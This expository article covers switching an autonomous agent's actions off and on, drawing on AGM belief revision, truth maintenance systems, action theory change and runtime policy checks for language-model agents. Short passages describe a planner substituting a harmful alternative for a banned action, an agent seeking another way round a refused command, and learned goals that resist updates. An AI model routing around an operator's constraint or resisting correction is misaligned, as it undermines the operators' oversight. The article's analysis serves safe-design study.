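# Revisable action constraints: switching an autonomous agent's actions off and on again

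## What it means to switch an agent's action off and on again

An autonomous agent is a program or robot that takes in information about its surroundings, chooses actions to reach a goal and carries them out without a person approving each step. Examples include household robots and language-model systems that read mail, run code or order goods for a user. What counts as an action depends on the system. For language-model agents, *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) counts tool calls (requests to a program outside the model), data retrieval, memory operations, publishing, handing a task to another agent, and even internal reasoning steps.

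An action type is a kind of action, such as deleting a message, rather than a single instance of it, such as deleting a particular message on Tuesday morning. A plan is a series of actions that the agent expects to reach its goal. A constraint rules out some actions the agent could otherwise take. Disabling an action type makes it unavailable to the agent, and re-enabling it makes it available again.

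Designers have ordinary reasons for wanting to switch an agent's actions off and on again. *I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) describes two robots that help an elderly man, Bob, with his medicine. If Bob starts on a heat-sensitive drug, the robots should no longer be able to carry his medicine into a warm area. If he later goes back to his old drug, that action is harmless again and there is no reason to withhold it.

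One way to get this flexibility would be for the agent to treat its available actions like beliefs, which it can retract and reinstate. Belief revision is already a developed theory, and *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) summarises its three basic operations: expansion adds a belief, contraction removes one, and revision adds one while removing whatever conflicts with it. The proposal for actions has no founding paper and has to be assembled from work on belief revision, reasoning about actions, control theory, reinforcement learning and the security of language-model agents. Some of that work comes close to the proposal. Galimullin and colleagues supply a logic of granting and revoking actions, and *Plan-belief Revision in Jason* gives an algorithm for revising an agent's beliefs when its plans can also be added or removed while it runs.

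### A mail agent with a full mailbox

Suppose an agent has to bring a mailbox under its storage quota. It can delete a message at a cost of 1, move it to a trash folder at a cost of 2, or archive it outside the mailbox at a cost of 3. The trash folder doesn't count toward the quota, and the server empties it after 30 days. The agent's planner looks for the plan with the lowest total cost that reaches the goal. If 40 messages have to go, deleting them costs 40, moving them to the trash costs 80, and archiving them costs 120, so the agent deletes them.

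The operator then disables deletion, because messages must not be lost. The planner's next-best plan moves all 40 messages to the trash, where they are permanently deleted within a month. Moving them to the trash is a substitute action, one that the planner chooses when its first choice is disabled and that may do the same harm. Archiving is the only action that respects the operator's reason for disabling deletion, but the planner has access only to the list of remaining actions, not to that reason.

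### Can, may and will

"The agent treats deletion as a revisable belief" could mean several things, because an agent can believe that it is able to delete a message, that it is allowed to, or that it will.

An agent's belief that it can perform an action is about its ability and the circumstances. In *How Do I Revise My Agent's Action Theory?*, for example, an agent at a coffee machine knows that it can buy coffee if it has a token. A statement of this form, that the agent can perform an action whenever a given condition holds, is an executability law. Such laws can turn out to be false. In *On Action Theory Change* (2014), the agent is queuing for coffee when the machine goes out of order, just after the customer ahead has bought, and it must accept that buying can fail in circumstances it had not known about. This revision changes the agent's beliefs about how its actions work, whereas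 revising a goal or a belief about current facts does not.

Under this reading, the operator disables deletion by getting the mail agent to believe that it can't delete. The planner then leaves out deletion, as it does any action it believes the agent can't perform. But the coffee agent changes its belief because something happened to the machine, whereas nothing has happened to the mail server. The operator's wish to keep messages is a good reason not to delete them, but it isn't evidence that the delete command would fail. If the server would still accept the command, the constraint works only by making the agent's beliefs about the server less accurate.

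A mail agent's belief that it may delete mail is about a norm, a rule about what an agent may or must do, regardless of what it is able to do. If the agent revises this belief, it still knows that the delete command works and what it would do. It can tell the user that the mailbox is full because deletion is not allowed, whereas an agent that has lost the belief that it can delete mail could only report that it knows of no way to do so. The weakness is that a norm binds the agent only as far as its planner prioritizes norms over plan cost.

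The two readings also differ on whether the agent can still do its job. In *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, an agent is capable of a task if at least one sequence of actions it can execute reaches the goal, and reliably capable if at least one such sequence also satisfies the policies in force. If only deletion is forbidden, the mail agent is still both, because it can archive instead. If all three actions are forbidden, it is still capable but no longer reliably capable. Galimullin and colleagues in effect treat the two notions as one, because they use revoking an action as a way of regulating what agents are permitted to do, so a forbidden action is one the agent no longer has.

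The agent's belief that it will delete belongs with its intentions. Van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, model an agent as a database of beliefs, including beliefs about which actions are available now and later, and intentions, each an action paired with a time, which together can form a plan. Whatever follows from the beliefs and intentions combined is a "weak" belief, because it holds only as long as the intentions do. Their example is Bobby, a household robot with enough money for groceries or cleaning equipment but not both. Once Bobby intends to buy food, it weakly believes that it will be able to cook in the afternoon, so it can plan dinner. If Bobby learns that the money is not there, it must drop the intention and the belief about cooking, and may have to drop other plans too. This model assumes that actions have certain effects, while Motamed,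 Alechina and colleagues, in *Revising Beliefs and Intentions in Stochastic Environments*, study how beliefs and intentions interact when chance plays a part.

Revising only the "will" belief does little to help the mail agent's operator. The agent drops its intention to delete 40 messages at noon, along with the weak belief that the mailbox will then have room. But the mailbox is still over quota and deletion is still the easiest remedy, so the planner can immediately restore the intention. For the change to last, what the agent "can" or "may" do has to change too.

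Even a change to "can" is not always enough. In van Zee and colleagues' account, an agent can intend an action without believing that its preconditions (the conditions that make the action possible) hold, as long as it does not believe that they fail. So if an operator only removes the belief that deletion is possible, the agent has no view on the matter and can coherently go on intending to delete. To remove the intention, the operator has to add the belief that deletion is impossible.

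Their framework also shows what can go wrong without a notion of "may". Suppose Bobby intends to buy both food and equipment, and can rob a bank between the two purchases. If that is the only way to afford both, the database can entail that Bobby will rob the bank, even if Bobby wants to avoid robbing banks under all circumstances. Van Zee and colleagues flag this as a complication they have to deal with.

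Philosophers have long disputed whether an intention is a belief. Marušić and Schwenkler argue in *Intending is Believing* that to intend to do something is to believe, on the basis of practical reasoning, that one will do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) sets out the main objections. A forgetful man can intend to mail his bills on the way to work without believing that he will. People also form intentions without first having sufficient evidence that they will act on them. If intentions were beliefs, deciding would then be what Paul Grice called "a case of licensed wishful thinking".

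Marušić and Schwenkler claim that evidence that an action will be difficult need not make an agent give up its belief that it will act, since the rational response may be to try harder or find another way. Only evidence that the action is impossible rationally requires the agent to weaken or revise that belief. They do not apply this claim to the mail agent, but if it applies, a refused delete command can have different effects depending on how the agent classifies the refusal. An agent that treats the refusal as a difficulty has a reason to look for another way to carry out the deletion.

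### Where the constraint takes effect

After deciding which of these to change, an operator also has to choose where to intervene. The enforcement point is the place where a constraint takes effect, which can be the agent's beliefs, its learned policy, or a check outside the agent.

If the agent keeps explicit beliefs about its actions, the operator can disable deletion by editing them, for instance by removing the executability law for deletion or adding a norm against it, and can re-enable deletion by reversing the edit. This works only if the agent checks those beliefs before it acts, and many agents do not. *Adaptive Cognitive Agents Updating Action Descriptions and Plans* deals with belief-desire-intention programs, a common design for high-level control of autonomous systems, in which a programmer writes the plans in advance. The plans determine which actions the agent takes and rely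 on implicit assumptions about how those actions behave. A mail agent with a prewritten routine for deleting the oldest messages whenever the quota is exceeded would keep deleting them, whatever its beliefs, until someone changed the routine as well.

An agent's beliefs can also change back after an operator edits them. Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque, in *Changing Beliefs about Domain Dynamics in the Situation Calculus*, model agents that change their beliefs about the preconditions and effects of actions as they interact with the world. This is desirable in general, but if such an agent saw another program delete a message, it might conclude from good evidence that deletion works after all, and so undo the operator's edit.

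A learned policy is a rule for choosing actions, produced by training and usually stored as the weights of a neural network. It has no separate entry for deletion that an operator could remove. To disable deletion in the policy itself, the operator has to train the agent further, for example by penalising deletions, until it stops choosing them. Re-enabling deletion requires training in the opposite direction, which may not fully undo the first round. The operator could instead reload a saved copy of the old weights, which restores the old policy exactly but discards everything else the agent has learned since.

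An operator can use a separate program to inspect each action the agent attempts and allow or block it, without changing the agent's beliefs or weights. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes several such systems for language-model agents. AgentSpec lets developers write rules that consist of a trigger, a condition and an enforcement mechanism. Progent checks every tool call against a policy based on the tool's name and arguments. FORGE enforces policies independently of the agent's reasoning, and these policies can depend on earlier events, possibly across several agents. In a system like Progent, an operator can disable deletion by adding a rule that blocks calls to the delete tool, and re-enable it by removing the rule.

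A check can block only the actions that pass through it. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites the security principle of complete mediation, under which every security-relevant operation must pass an authoritative boundary. If the mail agent can also run a script that talks to the server directly, a rule about the delete tool won't stop the script from deleting messages. A check can also block an action because that action and the steps before it already amount to a violation, but preventing violations does not guarantee that the agent finishes its task. The mail agent may obey a rule against deleting messages and still never get under quota. Because the check doesn't change the agent's beliefs, the agent may keep planning to delete messages until it receives a refusal, and perhaps afterwards.

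### Restoration, plans and control

Possible designs differ in how the operator disables the action type, whether re-enabling it restores the original state, what happens to the agent's plans, and who can reverse the change.

Restoration is the property that disabling an action type and then re-enabling it gives back exactly the original state. Write $s$ for the state of whatever the operator changes (the beliefs, the policy or the list of rules), $D_a(s)$ for the state after disabling action type $a$, and $E_a(s)$ for the state after enabling it. Restoration holds if

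$$E_a(D_a(s)) = s.$$

The property concerns the agent and its rules, not the world, so messages that the agent archived in the meantime stay archived. An operator can easily violate it. If the mail agent could originally delete only messages more than a year old, and the operator disables deletion and later re-enables it by stating only that deletion is available, the agent can now delete newer messages too. The counterpart in belief revision is the recovery postulate, which requires that contracting by a belief and then adding it back restores every belief that was lost.

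Plans need a separate answer because a plan can remain in place after the state it was based on has changed. When deletion is allowed again, the mail agent may be halfway through archiving. It could finish archiving at 3 per message, or replan and delete the rest at 1. Restoring its beliefs or rules does not determine which it will do. An agent that kept its intention to delete, because only an outside check blocked it, might resume deleting where the check stopped it.

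The designs differ in who can reverse a change. Progent can narrow an agent's privileges automatically, but expanding them needs separate approval. Deletion is therefore easy to switch off, but someone with the authority must decide to switch it on again. In the design by Galimullin and colleagues, robots can work out which action they lack and ask the system administrator to grant it, but the administrator makes the decision. With a learned policy, the agent's own goals also matter. *Corrigibility Transformation* argues that many partially learned goals give an AI system an incentive to avoid further updates to those goals, and it proposes constructing goals that allow changes requested through designated channels. If an agent revises its own beliefs about what it can do, the process that removed deletion from its options can also restore it without involving the operator.

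## Giving up a belief and getting it back

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard theory of belief revision in 1985, and their initials gave it its name, AGM.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), AGM grew partly out of attempts to formalise changes in norms rather than beliefs. Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied changes in legal codes. Suppose a town's code bans vehicles from the park and also classes bicycles as vehicles. A council that wants to repeal the ban on bicycles can't strike it out, because it isn't written in the code but follows from those two provisions. The council has to give up or weaken one of them, and logic alone doesn't determine which. Removing a belief that follows from other beliefs raises the same problem.

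AGM takes a set of beliefs and an input, and returns a new set. It doesn't represent time or record why a change was made. Researchers who later applied it to norms had to modify it considerably. In 2010, for example, Governatori and Rotolo added an explicit representation of time so that their model of legislation could handle retroactive changes.

### The operations and their postulates

In AGM, an agent's beliefs form a belief set, a set of sentences $K$ that contains everything that follows from it. Formally, $K = Cn(K)$, where $Cn(A)$ is the set of all logical consequences of $A$. No real agent reasons this perfectly. The philosopher Isaac Levi replied that a belief set holds what an agent is committed to believing, which is more than it actually believes.

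Expansion by a sentence $p$ is $K + p = Cn(K \cup \{p\})$, contraction is written $K \div p$, and revision is written $K * p$. AGM builds revision out of the other two operations, by first removing the negation of $p$ and then adding $p$:

$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p.$$

Expansion has only one possible result, but contraction usually has several. AGM therefore sets conditions that any reasonable contraction should meet. The six basic ones are:

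| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | $K \div p = Cn(K \div p)$ | The result is again a belief set. |
| Success | If $p \notin Cn(\varnothing)$, then $p \notin K \div p$ | The belief goes, unless it is a logical truth. |
| Inclusion | $K \div p \subseteq K$ | Contraction adds no new beliefs. |
| Vacuity | If $p \notin K$, then $K \div p = K$ | Removing a belief the agent doesn't hold changes nothing. |
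| Extensionality | If $p$ and $q$ are logically equivalent, then $K \div p = K \div q$ | The wording of the belief makes no difference. |
| Recovery | $K \subseteq (K \div p) + p$ | Adding the belief back returns everything that was lost. |

Two supplementary postulates deal with conjunctions. Beliefs that survive both contraction by $p$ and contraction by $q$ must also survive contraction by "$p$ and $q$". If contracting by "$p$ and $q$" removes $p$, it must also remove everything that contracting by $p$ alone would remove.

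Recovery is the only one of the six postulates that limits how much an agent may lose. Without it, an agent could respond to any request to remove a held belief by deleting every belief except the logical truths, and still satisfy the other five. For an agent's actions, this would be like disabling every action in order to disable one type.

### One contraction, step by step

Suppose an office agent can send messages and payments, and the payments go to the bank as messages. Let $p$ be "sending messages is available" and $q$ be "sending payments is available". The agent believes both, so $K = Cn(\{p, q\})$. If we build sentences only from $p$ and $q$ and count logically equivalent ones as one, $K$ has eight members: $p \wedge q$, $p$, $q$, $p \leftrightarrow q$, $p \vee q$, $p \to q$, $q \to p$ and the logical truth $\top$.

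The operator wants to disable messages, which here means contracting by $p$. The first step is to find the remainders, the largest subsets of $K$ that do not imply $p$. There are two:

$$R_1 = \{q,\; p \vee q,\; p \to q,\; \top\}, \qquad R_2 = \{p \leftrightarrow q,\; p \to q,\; q \to p,\; \top\}.$$

Neither $R_1$ nor $R_2$ can be any larger. For instance, adding $q \to p$ to $R_1$ would let the agent derive $p$ from $q$, and so would adding $q$ to $R_2$.

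Next, a selection function picks the remainder or remainders most worth keeping. $R_1$ keeps payments available but gives up the fact that payments depend on messages. The bank connection does work that way, so a sensible selection function picks $R_2$.

The last step keeps only what all the selected remainders share. Only $R_2$ was selected, so the result is $R_2$. If the function had ranked the two remainders equally, the result would have been only $p \to q$ and $\top$.

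This procedure is partial meet contraction, and AGM's central theorem is that an operation on a belief set satisfies the six basic postulates exactly when it is a partial meet contraction. Always selecting a single remainder is allowed, but Doyle (1991), in *Rational Belief Revision*, notes that if an agent revises its beliefs with such contractions, accepting a sentence it used to deny makes it accept or deny every sentence in the language.

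In the example, disabling messages has also disabled payments, because $q$ is not in $R_2$. If the operator adds $p$ back, the agent derives $q$ from $p$ and $p \to q$. Both action types are available again, and $K$ is fully restored.

### Recovery as a form of restoration

Restoration requires exactly the original state, whereas recovery only guarantees that nothing stays lost. But contraction adds nothing, and $p$ was in $K$ to begin with, so putting $p$ back can't produce anything outside $K$ either. For any belief that the agent held,

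$$(K \div p) + p = K.$$

This works because every remainder contains the conditional $p \to q$ for every belief $q$ in $K$. Adding $p \to q$ to a set $B$ that does not imply $p$ never makes it imply $p$. If it did, $B$ alone would imply $(p \to q) \to p$, which is equivalent to $p$ in classical logic, so $B$ would already imply $p$. A remainder is a largest subset of $K$ that does not imply $p$, so it always includes the conditional. Each belief removed with $p$ therefore leaves behind a conditional that restores it when $p$ is added back.

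When someone regains a belief they had given up, it sometimes seems natural that whatever depended on it returns too. *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* gives the example of someone who believes they have enough money for the movies, realises that their wallet is at home, and then finds a twenty in their pocket, which restores the old belief.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's best-known counterexample to recovery is about Cleopatra. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A knowledgeable friend then explains that the book is a novel, and the reader stops believing that she had a child. Later, a reliable source says that she did have a child. The reader should now believe only that she had a child, but under recovery the beliefs in a son and a daughter also come back, although the novel was their only support.

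The office agent has the same problem. Suppose the operator disabled messages because the agent was sending spam, and this also disabled payments. A month later the spam problem is fixed and the operator re-enables messages. Recovery makes payments available again too, although nobody has reviewed them. Nobody adopted the conditional responsible, "if messages are available, payments are available", as a policy. It was in the belief set only because it follows logically from "payments are available".

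Re-enabling a narrower action type still brings back other actions that were disabled with the broader one. In another counterexample to recovery in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone gives up the belief that George is a criminal, and with it the belief that he is a mass murderer. If they then learn that George is a shoplifter, recovery requires them to believe again that he is a mass murderer, because a shoplifter is a criminal. Similarly, if an operator re-enables only appointment reminders, payments return too, because a reminder is a kind of message.

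### Belief bases

One way to avoid this result is to store fewer sentences. A belief base is a set of sentences that need not contain its own consequences. It lists the beliefs that the agent holds in their own right, and the agent keeps a derived belief only as long as it keeps beliefs that support it.

Let the office agent's base be $A = \{p,\; q,\; q \to p\}$. Its consequences are exactly the belief set $K$ from before. To contract by $p$, find the largest subsets of $A$ that do not imply $p$. Such a subset can't contain $p$ itself, and it can't contain both $q$ and $q \to p$, so the remainders are $\{q\}$ and $\{q \to p\}$. Select the second, as before, to keep the fact about the bank connection. Then add $p$ back:

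$$A \div p = \{q \to p\}, \qquad (A \div p) \cup \{p\} = \{q \to p,\; p\}.$$

Both remaining sentences are true if messages are available and payments are not, so $q$ does not follow from them. Recovery therefore fails, and payments stay off. Payments came back in the belief set because of the conditional $p \to q$, which was never in the base.

The same behaviour is a nuisance if the operator disabled messages only for an hour's maintenance. Nothing was wrong with payments, but someone now has to remember to restore them separately.

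Results also depend on how the base is written. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately, while Bob infers the second from the first because he believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party opposes it, Abe still expects Smith to vote in favour and Bob expects her not to. By the same reasoning, two agents with the same available actions could lose different ones when an operator disables the same action in both.

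Doyle describes a contraction by Bernhard Nebel that operates on a base and adds a sentence to guarantee recovery. For the office agent, Nebel's formula turns the whole base into a single sentence equivalent to $p \to q$, so restoring messages also restores payments. Doyle objects that a later contraction may discard this sentence, and with it all that was left of the original base.

Dropping recovery while keeping belief sets has proved harder. Severe withdrawal, which Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied in detail, does so, but it has a serious drawback. Of any two beliefs that are not logical truths, even unrelated ones, there is at least one whose removal also removes the other. If someone believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, and she can give up the first belief alone, then she can't give up the second alone. For an agent, disabling the printer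 might also disable the calendar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards constructing a plausible contraction on belief sets without recovery as an open problem. Hansson's later theory, descriptor revision, chooses directly among whole candidate belief sets, and the encyclopedia notes that recovery does not hold in it.

Bases also have a practical advantage, because a belief set is usually infinite. Even if an agent can represent one finitely, it may be unable to compute the contraction. Klumpp and Ribeiro (2024), in *Effective AGM Belief Contraction*, prove that, within a wide class of logics, any logic that can express infinitely many non-equivalent sentences has uncomputable AGM contractions. One such logic is linear temporal logic, which can express rules such as "never send a payment until someone has approved it". They also identify an infinite class of computable contractions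 for this logic.

### The defence of recovery

Defenders of recovery reply that the counterexamples rely on information that AGM belief sets leave out. *Recovery recovered* (2001) discusses the examples of Hansson and Levi, in which applying the postulate seems counter-intuitive. In the Cleopatra story, everyone knows that both beliefs came from one book and that the book has lost its authority. A belief set is a bare list of sentences that includes neither fact, so it is reasonable to remove as little from it as possible.

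On this view, the reader of the novel gave up the belief that Cleopatra had a child and also the belief "if she had a child, she had a son", because only the novel supported it. AGM's extensions can express this with package contraction, which removes several sentences at once. For the office agent, the operator can contract $K$ by the package $\{p,\; p \to q\}$ while keeping $q \to p$. The result is $Cn(\{q \to p\})$. Adding $p$ back then gives messages without payments, as it did with the belief base.

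The defence works logically, but it puts a burden on the operator. With recovery, switching messages back on also restores every action that was switched off with them, unless the operator remembers to name exceptions in advance. With a base like the one above, those actions stay off until someone restores them. The base has the safer default if a dependent action can do serious harm, because an action the operator forgets stays off.

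### Keeping the reasons

If the problem is that a belief set leaves out the reasons for beliefs, a program can store those reasons. Truth maintenance systems did this before AGM existed. Almeida and Casals describe these systems as recording which beliefs support which others and using those records to work out what an agent should still believe after a change.

In Jon Doyle's 1979 system, each belief has one or more justifications and is labeled "in" if the agent currently accepts it or "out" if it does not. A justification can require some beliefs to be "in" and others to be "out". When a belief loses its last valid justification, the system labels it "out" but keeps the belief and its justifications in memory. If one of these justifications becomes valid again, the system changes the label back to "in", and the agent doesn't have to repeat the reasoning.

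Suppose the only justification for "payments are available" is that messages are available and the finance department has approved payments. Disabling messages then disables payments too. When messages return, payments return only if the approval still stands, so they stay off if finance withdrew it during the month of the spam problem. The Cleopatra example is no longer a problem either, because the belief that she had a son depends on trusting the book, and the new source doesn't restore that trust.

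The requirement that some beliefs be out also gives the operator a simple way to switch actions off and on. If the justification for "messages are available" requires that "messages are banned" be out, the operator can disable messages by adding the ban and re-enable them by withdrawing it, without changing the justification.

Even so, restoration can fail. Suppose an agent notifies customers by email unless it is using chat, and by chat unless it is using email, and it starts with email. If the operator disables email, the agent switches to chat. When the operator re-enables email, the agent is already using chat, so the justification for email is still not valid. The agent stays with chat, although every switch is back in its original position.

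Johan de Kleer's assumption-based system of 1986 stores the reasons differently. It labels each belief with the smallest sets of assumptions from which the belief follows. For payments, one such set might be "the messaging switch is on" together with "finance has approved". Disabling messages removes the first assumption from the current set, and re-enabling them puts it back. The labels don't change, so the same assumptions give the agent the same beliefs. Before turning a switch back on, an operator can also look up which actions would return. The drawback is that the number of possible sets of assumptions doubles with each new assumption.

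### When changes keep arriving

So far the operator has disabled messages by removing a belief. This may be too weak, because in van Zee and colleagues' model an agent can go on intending an action until it believes that the action is impossible. To prevent this, the operator revises by $\neg p$, "messages are not available", and later re-enables messages by revising by $p$. The basic AGM postulates govern each revision separately, so they do not guarantee that the second revision restores $K$.

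Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four further postulates in 1997 for revisions that follow one another. With $a$ as the earlier input and $b$ as the later one, they are:

- **DP1:** if $b$ implies $a$, then $(K * a) * b = K * b$. An earlier input makes no difference if the later one already includes it.
- **DP2:** if $b$ implies $\neg a$, then $(K * a) * b = K * b$. An earlier input leaves no trace in the agent's beliefs if the later one contradicts it.
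- **DP3:** if $K * b$ implies $a$, then $(K * a) * b$ implies $a$. If $b$ alone would lead the agent to believe $a$, learning $a$ first doesn't spoil this.
- **DP4:** if $K * b$ does not imply $\neg a$, then $(K * a) * b$ does not imply $\neg a$. If $b$ alone would not lead the agent to reject $a$, neither does learning $a$ and then $b$.

DP2 guarantees restoration. If $\neg p$ is the earlier input and $p$ the later one, then $(K * \neg p) * p = K * p$, which equals $K$ because the agent originally believed $p$. Here too, payments come back when messages do. *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* argues that recovery captures the intuitions behind DP2, which would explain the shared result. DP2 is itself controversial.

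The agent regains the same set of beliefs, but may hold them less or more firmly than before. The four postulates are based on an ordering of possible situations by plausibility. Revising by $a$ preserves the order among situations where $a$ is true and the order among those where it is false, but it can shift one group relative to the other. After messages have been switched off and on again, the agent may therefore respond differently to the next evidence that they don't work. Researchers have proposed many rules for making this shift and disagree widely about which are adequate.

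All these revisions give the latest input priority over earlier beliefs, whatever its source, so the agent's own observations can still undo the operator's ban. Makinson's screened revision offers some protection by marking certain beliefs as a core and rejecting any input that conflicts with them. An operator could put the ban in the core, but would then need a method other than ordinary revision to lift it.

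The order and grouping of instructions also matter. Suppose the agent has no view on whether messages or the calendar are available, and the operator enables both with a single instruction, "messages and the calendar are available". Later the operator disables messages. This contradicts the first instruction, so under DP2 the agent ends up as if it had never received it, and no longer believes the calendar is available.

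Separate instructions can prevent this. If the operator enables the calendar, then enables messages and then disables them, DP2 cancels only the instruction about messages, so the calendar stays available. If the operator enables messages before the calendar and then disables messages, the postulates guarantee only that the agent does not believe the calendar is unavailable (DP4). The agent may again have no view on whether it is available.

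## Changing what an agent believes its actions can do

AGM treats "messages are available" as a sentence like any other, but to plan, an agent also has to know when it can execute an action and what the action's effects are. An action theory is a logical description of both. In *On Action Theory Change*, Ivan Varzinczak works out how to contract and revise such theories, using the coffee-buying agent from the earlier examples.

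### The coffee agent's laws

The agent keeps track of whether it has a token, whether it holds a coffee, and whether it holds a hot drink. Its only action is *buy*. The formula $[\mathit{buy}]\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true after every possible outcome of buying, and $\langle\mathit{buy}\rangle\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true after at least one. The symbol $\top$ stands for a sentence that is always true, and $\bot$ for one that is never true. So $\langle\mathit{buy}\rangle\top$ means that buying has at least one possible outcome, which is to say that the agent can buy. The formula $[\mathit{buy}]\bot$ means that $\bot$ is true after every possible outcome of buying. Since $\bot$ is never true, buying must have no possible outcomes, so the agent can't buy.

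| Kind of law | Example | Meaning | What could overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | $\mathit{coffee} \to \mathit{hot}$ | Coffee is always a hot drink. | The machine serves a cold coffee. |
| Effect | $\neg\mathit{coffee} \to [\mathit{buy}]\mathit{coffee}$ | If the agent has no coffee, buying gets it one. | The machine runs out of cups and the coffee runs away. |
| Executability | $\mathit{token} \to \langle\mathit{buy}\rangle\top$ | With a token, the agent can buy. | There is a blackout. |
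| Inexecutability | $\neg\mathit{token} \to [\mathit{buy}]\bot$ | Without a token, the agent can't buy. | Coffee becomes free for everybody. |

Formally, an inexecutability law is an effect law whose effect is impossible. The theory has three more effect laws: buying uses up the token, an agent that already holds a coffee still holds it after buying, and the same is true of a hot drink.

Executability laws are the most likely to be wrong, because nobody can list every condition an action depends on (the qualification problem). The agent might have a token and still fail to buy because its arm is rusty and stuck. Varzinczak's approach lets an engineer write a rough law and contract it when exceptions turn up.

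### Removing an arrow

A Kripke model represents an action theory as a diagram of the possible states of the world, with arrows from each state to the states that an action can lead to. The coffee model has six states, because its three facts allow eight combinations and the static law excludes the two in which the agent holds a coffee but no hot drink. The agent has a token in three of the six states, and each of these has one *buy* arrow, which leads to the state where the agent has no token and holds a hot coffee. The other three states have no *buy* arrows.

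The agent believes whatever is true in all the models it considers, so to make it give up a law, the operator must add a model in which the law fails. Contracting by $\mathit{token} \to \langle\mathit{buy}\rangle\top$ copies the existing model, removes *buy* arrows from the copy until some state with a token has none left, and keeps the copy alongside the original.

The copy should differ from the original as little as possible. Let $W$ be the set of states, $R$ the set of arrows, and $X \mathbin{\triangle} Y$ the things that are in $X$ or $Y$ but not both. A model with states $W'$ and arrows $R'$ is at least as close to the original as one with $W''$ and $R''$ if

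$$W \mathbin{\triangle} W' \subsetneq W \mathbin{\triangle} W'', \quad\text{or}\quad W \mathbin{\triangle} W' = W \mathbin{\triangle} W'' \text{ and } R \mathbin{\triangle} R' \subseteq R \mathbin{\triangle} R''.$$

Changes to the states thus matter more than changes to the arrows. The definition compares sets by inclusion, not size. If it counted arrows, contraction would favour states where the action has a single outcome, because a state with two outcomes requires removing two arrows. But there is no reason to think that exceptions occur only in single-outcome states.

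In the coffee model, removing one arrow is enough. There are three to choose from, so there are three equally good contractions.

### Rewriting the laws

Engineers write laws rather than diagrams, so Varzinczak also gives an algorithm that works on the text of the theory. To contract by an executability law, it goes through the states in which the law's condition holds. For each one, it produces a version of the theory in which every executability law for the action makes an exception of that state. With a token, the agent may already hold a hot coffee, hold some other hot drink, or hold nothing hot. Making an exception of the last case gives

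$$(\mathit{token} \wedge (\mathit{coffee} \vee \mathit{hot})) \to \langle\mathit{buy}\rangle\top,$$

so the agent can count on buying only if it already has a hot drink. The engineer then chooses among the three theories. None of them fits a blackout very well, because the theory has no atom for electricity and can only describe exceptions in terms of tokens and drinks.

Each independent fact added to the description doubles the number of candidate theories but leaves the number of laws unchanged. The operator of a mail agent that tracks twenty such facts would have more than a million theories to choose from.

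The algorithm matches the diagrams only if the theory is modular, meaning that its static laws alone imply every fact about possible states that the whole theory implies. Suppose an engineer writes that the agent can always buy, but keeps the law that it can't buy without a token. Together these laws imply that the agent always has a token, although the static laws alone don't imply this. If the engineer then contracts the claim that the agent can buy without a token, the algorithm also changes which states the agent considers possible, adding states in which it has no token.

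An operator could easily make this mistake when disabling an action. If the operator adds "with a token, the agent can't buy" but forgets to remove "with a token, the agent can buy", the agent can conclude that it will never have a token. The mail agent could similarly conclude that its mailbox is never over quota. Existing algorithms can find these hidden consequences and make any action theory modular. Contraction keeps a modular theory modular, so the engineer needs to check only once.

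### Which postulates hold

For any action theory, contraction never adds beliefs, and contracting by a law the agent doesn't hold changes nothing. If the theory is modular, equivalent theories and laws give equivalent results, and adding a contracted law back recovers the original beliefs (recovery). Contraction also removes the law it targets (success), unless that law follows from the static laws alone. For example, if a static law rules out ever having a token, "with a token, the agent can buy" is trivially true, so no contraction can remove it.

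The example satisfies recovery, since adding back $\mathit{token} \to \langle\mathit{buy}\rangle\top$ makes the weakened law redundant and gives the agent exactly the beliefs it started with. The office agent's belief base lost payments permanently because contraction deleted whole sentences. An action theory is also a finite list of sentences, but Varzinczak's algorithm weakens laws instead of deleting them, so adding the contracted law back restores exactly what was lost.

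Contracting a static law can also disable an action that nobody meant to disable. When the agent learns that coffee can be cold, it has to allow for states it had thought impossible, and it doesn't know how buying works in them. The algorithm assumes that buying is impossible in those states until someone revises the theory. Varzinczak proves that no minimal-change operator for static laws can always preserve both the effect laws and the executability laws. He gives up executability laws because they are more likely to be wrong. This is also a cautious default, since an agent in unfamiliar circumstances loses actions rather than gaining them.

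### Switching buying off and on

Contraction is too weak to disable an action type. After contracting by the executability law, the agent can still count on buying in two of the three states with a token. The operator could contract by a more specific law for each state, but that would remove only the assurance that buying works. The original model would still be among those the agent considers, so the agent would have no view on whether it can buy. On van Zee and colleagues' account, it could then coherently keep intending to buy.

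An earlier operator by Herzig, Perrussel and Varzinczak (2006) removes the assurance in every state where the condition holds, and can even leave the agent believing that the action is impossible there. Varzinczak criticizes this as a violation of minimal change, although a person who wants to disable an action may want this result.

With Varzinczak's newer operators, disabling buying requires revising by the inexecutability law $\mathit{token} \to [\mathit{buy}]\bot$. In the coffee model, this revision removes all three arrows. The recovery postulate does not apply here, because it is about contraction. AGM revision starts by removing the negation of the new sentence, but that step is not available here, because the negation of an action law is not an action law and *On Action Theory Change* has no operator for removing it.

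To re-enable buying, the operator revises by $\mathit{token} \to \langle\mathit{buy}\rangle\top$, which adds *buy* arrows to the model. A model without these arrows contains no information about what buying does, since every effect law about buying is trivially true in it. The effect laws still written in the theory therefore determine where the new arrows can lead. In the example, these laws allow only one destination, a state with a hot coffee and no token, so the revision restores the original arrows.

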